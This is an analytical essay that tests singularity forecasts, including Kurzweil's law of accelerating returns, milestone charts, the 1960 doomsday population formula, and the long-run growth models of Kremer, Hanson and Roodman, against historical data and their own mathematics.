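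This record is weak evidence about 2045. The graded predictions were for ten years ahead, whereas 2045 was 40 years away when Kurzweil published the date. They were also mostly about products that cheaper and smaller computers would make possible, so one correct assumption about hardware could make many of them come true at once. Forty-two percent is therefore not the probability that his next prediction will be right. Above all, grading the 172 statements could not test whether a billionfold excess of machine computation would transform human life, because nothing comparable had happened by 2009.

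The forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020 is more relevant, because it lies on the same curve that leads to 2045, and it was wrong by a factor of at least 300. Kurzweil's next big test is in 2029, when his bet on the Turing test will be settled under terms that both sides accepted in advance. For 2045, he has named a level of hardware that anyone can check, but not the changes in human life that would count as a singularity. The way he scored his own predictions for 2009 suggests that someone else should decide whether those changes have happened.

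## Does Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns supply the longer pattern?

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity relies on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. If the law holds, it gives Kurzweil an answer to the objection that a few decades in one industry cannot support a forecast about all of history, because chips would be the latest stage of a process that began with the first living cells.

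Kurzweil argues for the law in two steps. First, he extends the record of computing back before the chip by plotting the computing speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers. The chart covers five technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, machines built from relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's Law describes. Each technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as the old one levels off. This is why Kurzweil could predict in 2001 that Moore's Law would end by 2019 and still expect computing to keep improving.

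In the second step, Kurzweil places computing in a longer series of milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the first tools tens of thousands. By AD 1000 a major technological change took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. Fisher and Severini note that Kurzweil eventually extended the law back to the Big Bang and came to describe the spread of order as the purpose of technological change.

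### The mathematical model

Kurzweil's model of computing has two main quantities. V is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that better computers help people add to that knowledge faster:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

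This result depends on speed being proportional to knowledge. If speed V is instead proportional to knowledge W raised to a power p, growth is exponential only when p equals 1. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. When p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and at p = ½ knowledge grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil calls p = 1 conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects. But p could be below 1 if researchers use up the easier ideas first, as the chip industry's rising research effort suggests.

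Exponential growth was also too slow to fit his data. On a logarithmic chart the 49 machines curved upward instead of forming a straight line. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil therefore added a third quantity, spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at some rate g:

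dW/dt = C₁C₂·e^(gt)·W.

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now C₁C₂·e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a double exponential,

W = W₀·exp[(C₁C₂/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

So the faster-than-exponential growth comes from the assumption that spending keeps growing. (The solution Kurzweil prints is a slip. It simplifies to an exponent proportional to t², so its growth rate rises in a straight line. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

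The fitted curve for calculations per second per $1,000 is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The fit reveals a problem with the explanation. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. The growth rate on the fitted curve rises 3.4-fold in a century, so spending on computation should have grown by only 1.2 percent a year since 1900, more slowly than the world economy. It actually grew from a handful of tabulating machines to one of the largest items in business investment. Extra spending must therefore have sped up progress far less than the model assumes. Chip research provides similar evidence. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research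 effort rose 18-fold, yet the growth rate of transistor counts did not rise. Research effort is not quite the same as Kurzweil's spending on computation, but if growth responded to it as his model suggests, transistor counts would have ended up growing 18 times as fast.

Kurzweil's curve has also been inaccurate since he published it, overstating what $1,000 bought in 2023 by a factor of several hundred. The doubling time is a more direct test, because it keeps shortening on his curve but stays constant in ordinary exponential growth. The curve gives a doubling time of eleven months for the early 2020s, but the figure for Pilz and colleagues' AI supercomputers was about two and a half years, or 1.7 years at the short end of the range. Those machines are unusual, but they use the most advanced chips, where one would expect any acceleration to appear.

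### One acceleration or a continuing one?

Computing sped up over the twentieth century, but the upward curve on Kurzweil's chart could come from either steady acceleration or a slow period followed by a fast one. The two explanations have very different implications for the future.

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Computer performance had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. In a working paper, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) estimated that efficiency improved only perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. That is 2.3 percent a year, or a doubling about every 30 years. He put the total improvement since 1900 at one to five trillion times, which leaves at least a hundred-billion-fold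 gain for the six decades after 1940. To achieve that, performance must have doubled about every 20 months.

This seems to contradict Kurzweil's figure for 1910 to 1950, since doubling every three years for 40 years is a 10,000-fold improvement. The two can be partly reconciled if most of the gain came in the 1940s, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. The average for the whole period would then be correct but misleading. But the fitted curve has no such jump and shows a gain of about 6,000-fold by 1940, before most of that change happened.

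If the history consists of two fairly steady growth rates with one break between them, the natural forecast is that the later rate will continue. If we start from Kurzweil's value for 2000 and double it every 20 months, $1,000 would buy about 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second in 2045. His curve gives a figure about seven million times higher, because its growth rate is already faster than that in 2000 and keeps rising.

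Some evidence suggests a further speedup after the war. Nordhaus reports that early studies of computer prices found declines of 15 to 30 percent a year, while more recent ones found 25 to 45 percent. At the earlier rates, computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two to four years, and at the later rates, every one to two and a half years. Some of the change may reflect better measurement, because studies that track performance find larger price declines than the official statistics do.

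In 2011 Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues examined long records of how well technology processes, stores and transmits information, and found growth faster than exponential. Their finding is better evidence than a single chart of computers, and it counts against a constant growth rate over the whole period. It is weaker evidence for continuing acceleration, because a record of slow growth in the first half and fast growth in the second also fits a faster-than-exponential formula better than a simple exponential.

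The choice of data matters too. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* objects that people have stretched Moore's reasoning about the cheapest way to make chips, often far beyond his assumptions, into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Kurzweil answers this kind of objection by arguing that component counts are too narrow a measure. He prefers speed per dollar because it also captures improvements in computer design, such as working on several instructions at once.

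That is a sensible choice for a forecast of computing, and it allows comparisons across different hardware. But someone must decide what counts as a calculation and how many a census tabulator and a modern processor each perform. Kurzweil changes the definition from 2000 onward, when his projection starts counting the simple operations of a neural network, which he estimates cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. By his own reckoning, this change alone brings the forecast forward by about six years.

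### Does another technology always take over?

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional, massively parallel computing to be the sixth technology. He says a successor usually proves itself in niche uses before the old technology reaches its limit. His example in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a reissue of earlier essays, is the vacuum tube. Around 1960 engineers could no longer shrink tubes and still keep a vacuum inside them, but by then transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

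Kurzweil was right about parallel computing, which now handles most AI computation. Manufacturers also stack memory chips in layers. But both still use silicon integrated circuits, and none of the more radical alternatives he listed in 2001, including carbon nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing, has replaced them. Growth in the density of the most advanced chips has slowed to a planned doubling time of about ten years. Someone could count stacked chips as the sixth technology and say that the transition has begun. But if any large improvement to the old technology counts as a new one, the claim that a new technology always arrives becomes almost impossible to refute.

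Even with a clear definition, five technologies give only four handovers from one technology to the next. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success when the underlying probability is unknown. After four successes in four attempts, it gives a 5/6 chance that the next handover will succeed, but only a 1/2 chance that the next five all will. The evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes, since people study computing partly because its handovers succeeded. The speed of passenger travel also rose through a series of technologies, from horses to trains to propeller aircraft to jets, but airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s.

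Growth also need not speed up when one technology successfully replaces another. If each technology multiplies performance by F over a lifetime of T years, the long-run growth rate is (ln F)/T. For growth to accelerate, successive technologies must bring larger improvements or have shorter lifetimes. An S-curve describes how a single technology matures, so it gives no reason to expect later technologies to do either.

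### The milestone curve

The second step of Kurzweil's argument has to extend the pattern beyond computing. His best-known chart of the milestones, in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots the time from each milestone to the next against the milestone's age. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. The points lie close to a straight line from the origin of life to the computer.

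A straight line on this chart is easy to produce. Suppose someone making a list of great events chooses about three from each tenfold range of ages, such as three between a million and ten million years ago and three between 100,000 and a million. Each event is then about 46 percent as old as the one before it. If a milestone happened *a* years ago, the next came 0.46*a* years ago, so the wait between them was

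*d* = *a* − 0.46*a* = 0.54*a*.

The wait is always the same fraction of the age, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with a slope of one, whatever the events are.

Milestones can be irregularly spaced and still fall close to a line on the chart. The wait from one milestone to the next can never be longer than the first one's age, because the next must fall between it and the present. If the wait varies between 10 and 90 percent of the age, the longest wait relative to age is nine times the shortest. On a chart covering eight or nine powers of ten, even that large variation looks like slight scatter.

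The chart still shows that the events people list become more frequent towards the present. If those events had come at regular intervals of 100 million years, most of the points would lie in a flat row. But the listed events would become more frequent even if the pace of change had been steady, as long as recent events were easier to find or seemed more important. Writing preserves events that would otherwise leave little trace, and a list made in 2001 is likely to include the World Wide Web because its readers use it. An inventor in 50,000 BC may have changed daily life just as much without leaving any evidence.

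Lists made in earlier centuries could help distinguish between the two explanations. If the acceleration is real and independent of the observer, a list made in 1500 should show events becoming more frequent towards some date well after 1500. If the pattern mostly reflects what people remember, the events should cluster around 1500.

The chart also does not measure one quantity at different dates, though each comparison on it may be reasonable. For the Cambrian period, Kurzweil gives the time in which many animal body plans evolved. For the printing press, mobile phones and the web, he gives the time they took to spread. For the nineteenth century, he says only that it had more technological change than the previous nine centuries combined.

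This uncertainty also affects his forecasts. Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress is doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. With smooth growth the total is about 15,000 years. This correction matters less to the argument than the ten-year doubling time. A change that took 150 years in AD 1000 and three years in 2000 has become 50 times faster, which is fewer than six doublings in a thousand years. Kurzweil explains the gap by saying that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but the milestones do not separately measure the recent rate.

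### Do the lists agree independently?

Kurzweil answered the charge that he chose events to fit the line by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, in *The Singularity Is Near*. The lists showed much the same trend, which is good evidence that he did not produce the line by choosing convenient events himself.

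It is much weaker evidence that the line is correct, because the lists are not independent. Their compilers relied on the same fossils, the same archaeology and often the same textbooks. If the errors in n lists have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the lists are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With fifteen lists and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but the number falls quickly even when the correlation is moderate.

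The formula also covers only errors that vary from list to list. If every compiler remembers recent events better than distant ones, averaging the lists does not reduce that bias. The people who made the fifteen lists all lived at about the same time, so agreement among the lists cannot show whether the acceleration results from looking back from the present.

### Could the curve be the first half of an S?

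Even if the milestones are accurate, curves other than an exponential can fit them. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites work by the forecaster Theodore Modis, who fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to 28 historical milestones. On such a curve, change is fastest at the midpoint, after which milestones become less frequent.

The early part of a logistic curve is almost exponential. When growth has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11 percent higher, and historical milestones are far too imprecise to show that difference. At the midpoint, the exponential is twice as high. Until growth has clearly begun to slow, the data are little help in determining where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. This supports Modis against anyone who treats the exponential as established, but it also makes his own forecast of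 a slowdown uncertain.

Jin and colleagues' own model of AI has the same difficulty. They counted the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the total with three logistic curves added together, one for each wave of AI research:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

Here a₀ is the starting level, aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ sets how gradually it rises. The fitted midpoints are 1957, 1993 and 2024, and the ceilings are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The sum explained 99.96 percent of the variation, compared with 94.5 percent for a simple exponential. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a new theoretical breakthrough. They consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

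The close fit is weak evidence for the forecast. The model has ten adjustable parameters, and cumulative totals rise smoothly, so a high score is easy to get. More seriously, the data end in 2023, before the estimated midpoint of the third wave, so the model predicts a slowdown that had not yet appeared. The estimated midpoint largely determines the fading date, because a logistic curve levels off as gradually as it rises.

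One of the rival formulas they tested, a log-periodic power law, fitted nearly as well as the three-wave model. Researchers use it to describe growth that accelerates with oscillations towards a critical date. It explained 99.95 percent of the variation. The two formulas scored 168.9 and 168.6, practically a tie, on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. The three-wave model did have smaller percentage errors, averaging 3 percent against 15 percent. But because a formula for approaching a critical date fits the data almost as well as one for levelling off, the data are not much use for ruling out a singularity.

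Jin and colleagues checked the result against the number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023, and again found a midpoint around 2024. This supports the timing, but counts of papers and famous systems both measure activity rather than ability. A system that can write software and solve advanced mathematics problems counts the same as one that only plays checkers. The number of new systems could therefore level off while their abilities kept growing, or the reverse.

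### Measuring complexity directly

A better test of the long pattern would measure some quantity over time instead of listing events. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) tried this for living things, using the length of the functional, non-repeated part of the genome as a rough measure of complexity. Across the major groups, from bacteria to mammals, this length doubled about every 376 million years.

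The points fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. Under Kurzweil's law, evolution should have accelerated as it acquired better tools. Sharov and Gordon see signs that growth was slightly faster than exponential, since complexity doubled two to three times more slowly in bacteria and archaea, the simpler single-celled organisms, than in the lineage leading to animals and plants. Over billions of years, however, this effect is small compared with the acceleration on the milestone curve.

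Their extrapolation also shows that a line can fit the data well and still mislead when extended beyond them. Extending the line back to a single pair of DNA letters puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and reached Earth from space. Other biologists have suggested that early evolution was much faster, because the first organisms had no competitors. If so, the trend did not hold in the period for which there are no data.

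To follow complexity beyond the genome, Sharov and Gordon had to change what they measured.

| Measure | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|
| Working length of the genome | 376 million years |
| Brain size in human ancestors | 3.2 million years |
| Number of Chinese characters | 825 years |
| Number of patents | 25 years |
| Number of scientific papers, 1900–1960 | 15 years |

The doubling time shrinks enormously down the table, and at first this looks like the law of accelerating returns. But each row measures something different, and Sharov and Gordon fit each with a constant doubling time. The acceleration appears only when someone joins the rows together and treats a pair of DNA letters, a cubic centimetre of brain, a written character and a patent as amounts of the same thing. A different choice of measures would give a different acceleration. (The Chinese figure is rough even on its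 own terms, since growth from 2,500 to 47,000 characters in 3,200 years means a doubling about every 760 years.)

They estimate from the last two rows that the complexity of civilisation doubles every 15 to 25 years. That is 16-fold to 100-fold growth over a century, which is fast but far slower than the growth of computing. They consider any singularity forecast based on a single technology flawed, because society moves money and effort to whichever industry is holding back the rest, and the bottleneck then moves elsewhere. They thought computing had already become a cheap commodity, so they expected further progress in it to be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades.

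That last prediction now looks wrong, because companies building AI compete for scarce computing power and pay billions of dollars for it. The general point is still sound, since rapid progress in one industry does not speed up all of society equally. But the figure of 15 to 25 years is little more than a guess. Counts of papers and patents depend on how universities reward publication and what patent offices allow, and neither count measures complexity directly. Sharov and Gordon are also extrapolating when they expect the doubling time to stay constant from now on. By their own account, it has fallen sharply several times, whenever a new way of processing information appeared, and they give no strong reason why AI could not be another.

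### One pattern or two?

If the law of accelerating returns connects the two steps of Kurzweil's argument, the computing record and the milestone curve should show the same process where they overlap, but they don't in the nineteenth century. Kurzweil sees more technological change in that century than in the previous nine, while Nordhaus finds that computing improved only perhaps tenfold in the hundred years before the Second World War. Computing then sped up abruptly when engineers began building electronic machines. If it had been following a general acceleration of technology, it should have been improving rapidly long before that.

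The two curves also have different mathematical shapes. A straight line with a slope of one on the milestone chart means that the wait between events is proportional to their age. The rate of events is therefore proportional to 1/(B − t), where B is the present, the date from which the chart measures ages. This is hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at B, so a chart made in 1900 with the same kind of spacing would have put the infinity in 1900. The computing curve is at most a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from the computing curve and a chosen level of hardware. The milestones make that date seem better supported, but the calculation doesn't use them.

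Kurzweil could reply that the milestone curve and the growth of computing are causally linked. DNA preserved the results of evolution, writing preserved what people had learned, and computers now help engineers design better computers. This is true, and it is a good reason to expect some acceleration when a new tool of this kind appears. But it doesn't let us calculate how large the acceleration will be, or derive the price of a calculation from the interval between great inventions. The century of computing and the milestone curve are therefore two patterns joined together, the first measured reasonably well and the second largely a product of how people choose events. A long-run pattern would be more convincing if it followed one quantity through both periods, and the main candidates are population and economic output.

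## Does the history of population and economic growth supply it?

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for world population that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at dates from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

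where N is the population and t is the year. The curve is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. Its typical error was about 7 percent, which is impressive for a curve with three adjustable numbers covering almost two thousand years. Unlike a chart of milestones, the curve follows a single quantity throughout.

The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni magazine of the University of Illinois, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek, but there was a serious idea behind it. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger population would cope better with nature and therefore grow faster.

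The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

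In October 2026, a few weeks before the final date, there are about 8.3 billion people. The formula gives more than a trillion.

The formula's population figures were too low for over thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. But the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has studied long-run growth. The formula needed the rate to keep rising, and actual growth fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s. By late 2022 the formula required growth of 25 percent a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have had to have roughly one baby a year, even if nobody died.

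The trend broke because people began having fewer children. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) cites United Nations figures showing that births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. One explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

Von Foerster and colleagues had thought their extrapolation was safe because it went only 4 percent beyond the period covered by the data. The 4 percent is correct in calendar years, but the curve doubles infinitely many times in that span. Nothing in the two thousand years of data indicated the change that began within a decade.

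### Why more people might mean faster growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the pattern a firmer theoretical basis with a model that combines two old ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. The second is that a larger population includes more potential inventors, and everybody can use an invention once it exists.

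Suppose the world's output is

Y = A·P^α,

where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so doubling the number of people less than doubles output. If population always adjusts until output per person equals a subsistence level m, then A·P^(α−1) = m, which means

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 2/3, every 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people. Now suppose that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so that technology grows at a percentage rate of gP, where g is a constant. The growth rate of population is then

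(dP/dt)/P = [g/(1−α)]·P.

The growth rate is proportional to population, so growth is hyperbolic with an exponent b of 1. Von Foerster's fitted curve has almost exactly the same exponent (1/0.99, or 1.01). Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found values of b between about 1.0 and 1.2.

The infinity depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If technology grows at a rate of gP·A^(−β), so that a higher β means a faster rise in difficulty, the same steps give

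b = 1 − β(1−α).

Jones, an economist whom Roodman cites, simulated growth since 25,000 BC with the equivalent of β = 0.5. With α = 2/3, that makes b about 0.8, and population still reaches infinity. But Bloom and colleagues estimate β = 3.1 for the American economy since 1930, which makes b slightly negative. Population then grows almost exponentially and never becomes infinite. Kremer's mechanism therefore does not guarantee hyperbolic growth, though a twentieth-century estimate may be a poor guide to ancient farming.

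Falling birth rates break the loop even if ideas stay as easy to find. When people use extra output to raise their incomes instead of having more children, better technology no longer produces more inventors. If population levels off, technology grows exponentially at the constant rate gP. If ideas also become harder to find, its growth slows. So the demographic change that made the 1960 forecast wrong also removed the supposed cause of the acceleration. For the loop to work again, something other than population would have to turn output into new ideas at an increasing rate.

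### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks history followed a different pattern. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised several times up to December 2000) describes world output over two million years as a few long periods of exponential growth. Each period, or growth mode, has a steady doubling time until a much faster mode takes over. The figures below are for the model he preferred in the May 2000 version.

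| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode | Growth in output due to this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times faster | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times faster | more than 590-fold so far |

Before foraging, Hanson used the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

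Hanson assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by one of the same three factors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought this might happen within a century. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000), a message to an online discussion list, he wrote that the paper basically predicted a "singularity".

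The forecast doubling time depends a good deal on the details of the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an earlier message, gave a range of one month to four years. The May 2000 paper gives 18 days to four years if the modes are simply added together. By December the doubling time was in days, and Hanson (2000) said only that history "weakly suggests" such a mode. Timing was a bigger problem for the preferred model, because the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did.

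The economic record has only two transitions to learn from, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third by comparing foragers with animal brains, but brain size doesn't measure economic output. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore looks much more precise than it is. Two or three past jumps of similar size are too few to rule out a next one ten times larger or smaller, or to show that there will be another.

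The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also comes from the model, since the world economy has never grown that fast. In Hanson's preferred version, industry takes over gradually and becomes the larger contributor only in 2020. The overall growth rate should then be halfway between the rates for farming and industry, so output should double about every 12.5 years. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. That one comparison doesn't refute the idea of growth modes, but the forecast starts from a growth rate that the economy was not approaching.

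### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, returned to continuous acceleration but allowed for historical accidents. His model can be written informally as

growth rate = s·y^b + δ + random shock.

Here y is world output, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ is usually negative, to represent lost knowledge and worn-out equipment. As in Kremer's model, a positive b makes growth hyperbolic.

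The shocks have lasting effects because growth depends on the level of output. A plague that reduces output also reduces later growth, and an early invention raises both. Roodman modeled history as infinitely many tiny steps, each with its own shock, using mathematics developed for diffusing particles and later adopted in finance. This let him calculate how likely each observed level of output was, given the one before it. He then chose the values of s, b, δ and the size of the shocks that made the whole record most likely.

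Roodman modelled output instead of population, so his model doesn't depend entirely on birth rates. An economy can reinvest what it produces in machines, education and research as well as in children. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he imagines an economy with one unit of technology and one unit of every other input, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Output rises to 2 × 2 = 4, because the other inputs have doubled and better technology makes them twice as productive. If the amount reinvested also quadruples, each input gains four units in the next generation and reaches six. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

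Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. Roodman objects that these models produce steady growth only because economists build it into them. This is a good reason not to treat steady growth as a law of economics. But his alternative relies on an assumption too, that societies keep reinvesting in much the same way as they get richer, and parents had fewer children as they got richer.

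His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. They give b = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the model projects infinite output at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years, and puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the model is correct, and the chance that the model is wrong is far larger.

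Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives only so much usable energy. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the same model produced an explosion followed by a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either grow enormously or shrink.

### How recent growth compares

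The model fits the long record fairly well, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of Roodman's forecast from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of forecasts from earlier data, while those since 1990 have been low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered through time. The run of high values during industrialisation and low ones recently suggests that the growth process itself changed.

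The gap is easier to see in growth rates. On a smooth curve with b = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output grows at

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5 percent a year

in 2019, 28 years before the end. Between 2000 and 2019 actual growth averaged about 3.7 percent. Between 2019 and 2025 the curve rises by 55 percent, whereas the world economy grew by less than a fifth, partly because of the pandemic. (A version of the paper posted in May 2026 still uses data that end in 2019.) Roodman's model allows for slow periods, so a few poor years do not rule it out, but the economy has been falling further behind the median forecast.

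The projected date of infinity has also moved later. When Roodman ended the same data series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. The projected singularity was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

### How good are the early figures?

Estimates of ancient population depend heavily on guesswork. Roman and Chinese censuses cover some places and periods, but for most of the world scholars infer numbers from how many people a given kind of farming or foraging could support. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones compiled the figures that Kremer and Roodman used for most of the period since 10,000 BC. Open Philanthropy quotes their admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

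Published estimates rarely differ by more than about 30 percent, partly because many authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. A database that climate researchers use gives margins of error of 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

The older figures are less reliable. Hanson's foraging mode relies on an estimate that there were half a million people between one million and 500,000 years BC. Roodman found that the land area and population density stated in the calculation behind it imply 9.65 million people, about 19 times as many. He wrote to the scholar responsible, who readily assumed that the published figure was a mistake. Hanson's other early estimate comes from genetic evidence about people whose descendants are alive today, so the total population at the time may have been much larger.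 His doubling time of 224,000 years for foragers is therefore very uncertain, and so is the size of the jump to farming.

The early output figures add little information to the population figures. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied four million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year to get $1.6 billion. From AD 1 onwards he used the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, only two of which are for years before 1500, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. For most of the record, then, output is population multiplied by a nearly constant income, so the acceleration of both series doesn't count as two separate confirmations. When Roodman fitted his model to income per person alone, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC.

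He tested how much errors in the data might matter by raising or lowering all the old figures, with larger changes for earlier dates. The median date of infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts every ancient figure in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the case where one is too high and the next too low. Adding three population estimates from before 10,000 BC had a much bigger effect on what the model implies about the past. The model then started a million years ago and gave humanity only about a 2 percent chance of ever reaching explosive growth, compared with almost 100 percent when it started in 10,000 BC without those estimates.

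### Continuous acceleration or one transition?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argued that the premodern data cannot support a hyperbolic trend. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at newer evidence, including studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to track population. Most of it showed no clear hyperbolic pattern, and the evidence he considered best was weakly in tension with one.

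Economic growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel argues that this could have been a single transition from one kind of economy to another. Premodern economies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, most people worked on farms, and organised research hardly existed. He thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a trend that had been running for ten thousand years.

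In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano shows how much the evidence for acceleration can depend on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would give about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. The usual estimates, from four million people to around 200 million, imply only about 50-fold growth over that earlier period, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same method gives about 100-fold growth for the earlier period. Given the uncertainty about the population in 10,000 BC, that is close enough to 50-fold that the figures no longer show an acceleration.

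Christiano accepted that this part of the record was probably too unreliable to use, but he did not accept that a single transition was therefore as likely as continuous acceleration. With so little data, much depends on which explanation was more plausible beforehand, and he thought continuous acceleration was because it needs fewer adjustable parameters. Hanson's preferred model has eight, whereas a simple hyperbola has three. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, so the model's average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, is less impressive than it appears. Christiano also pointed out that belief in separate agricultural and industrial revolutions comes partly from the same history that Garfinkel distrusts.

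The data since 1500 are better, and Christiano said they clearly show growth accelerating over several centuries instead of jumping from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over a few centuries would look the same. Both are right about the shape of the curve, so it cannot settle their disagreement. Part of the early growth may also have come from an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

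The argument about parameters works well against Hanson's particular curve. It is weaker as a defence of the claim that growth is still accelerating, because a simple hyperbola does not predict the slowdown since the 1960s. Fitting that period as well requires adding parameters or assuming a run of bad luck. Christiano acknowledged that several decades of slower growth should raise the probability of stagnation.

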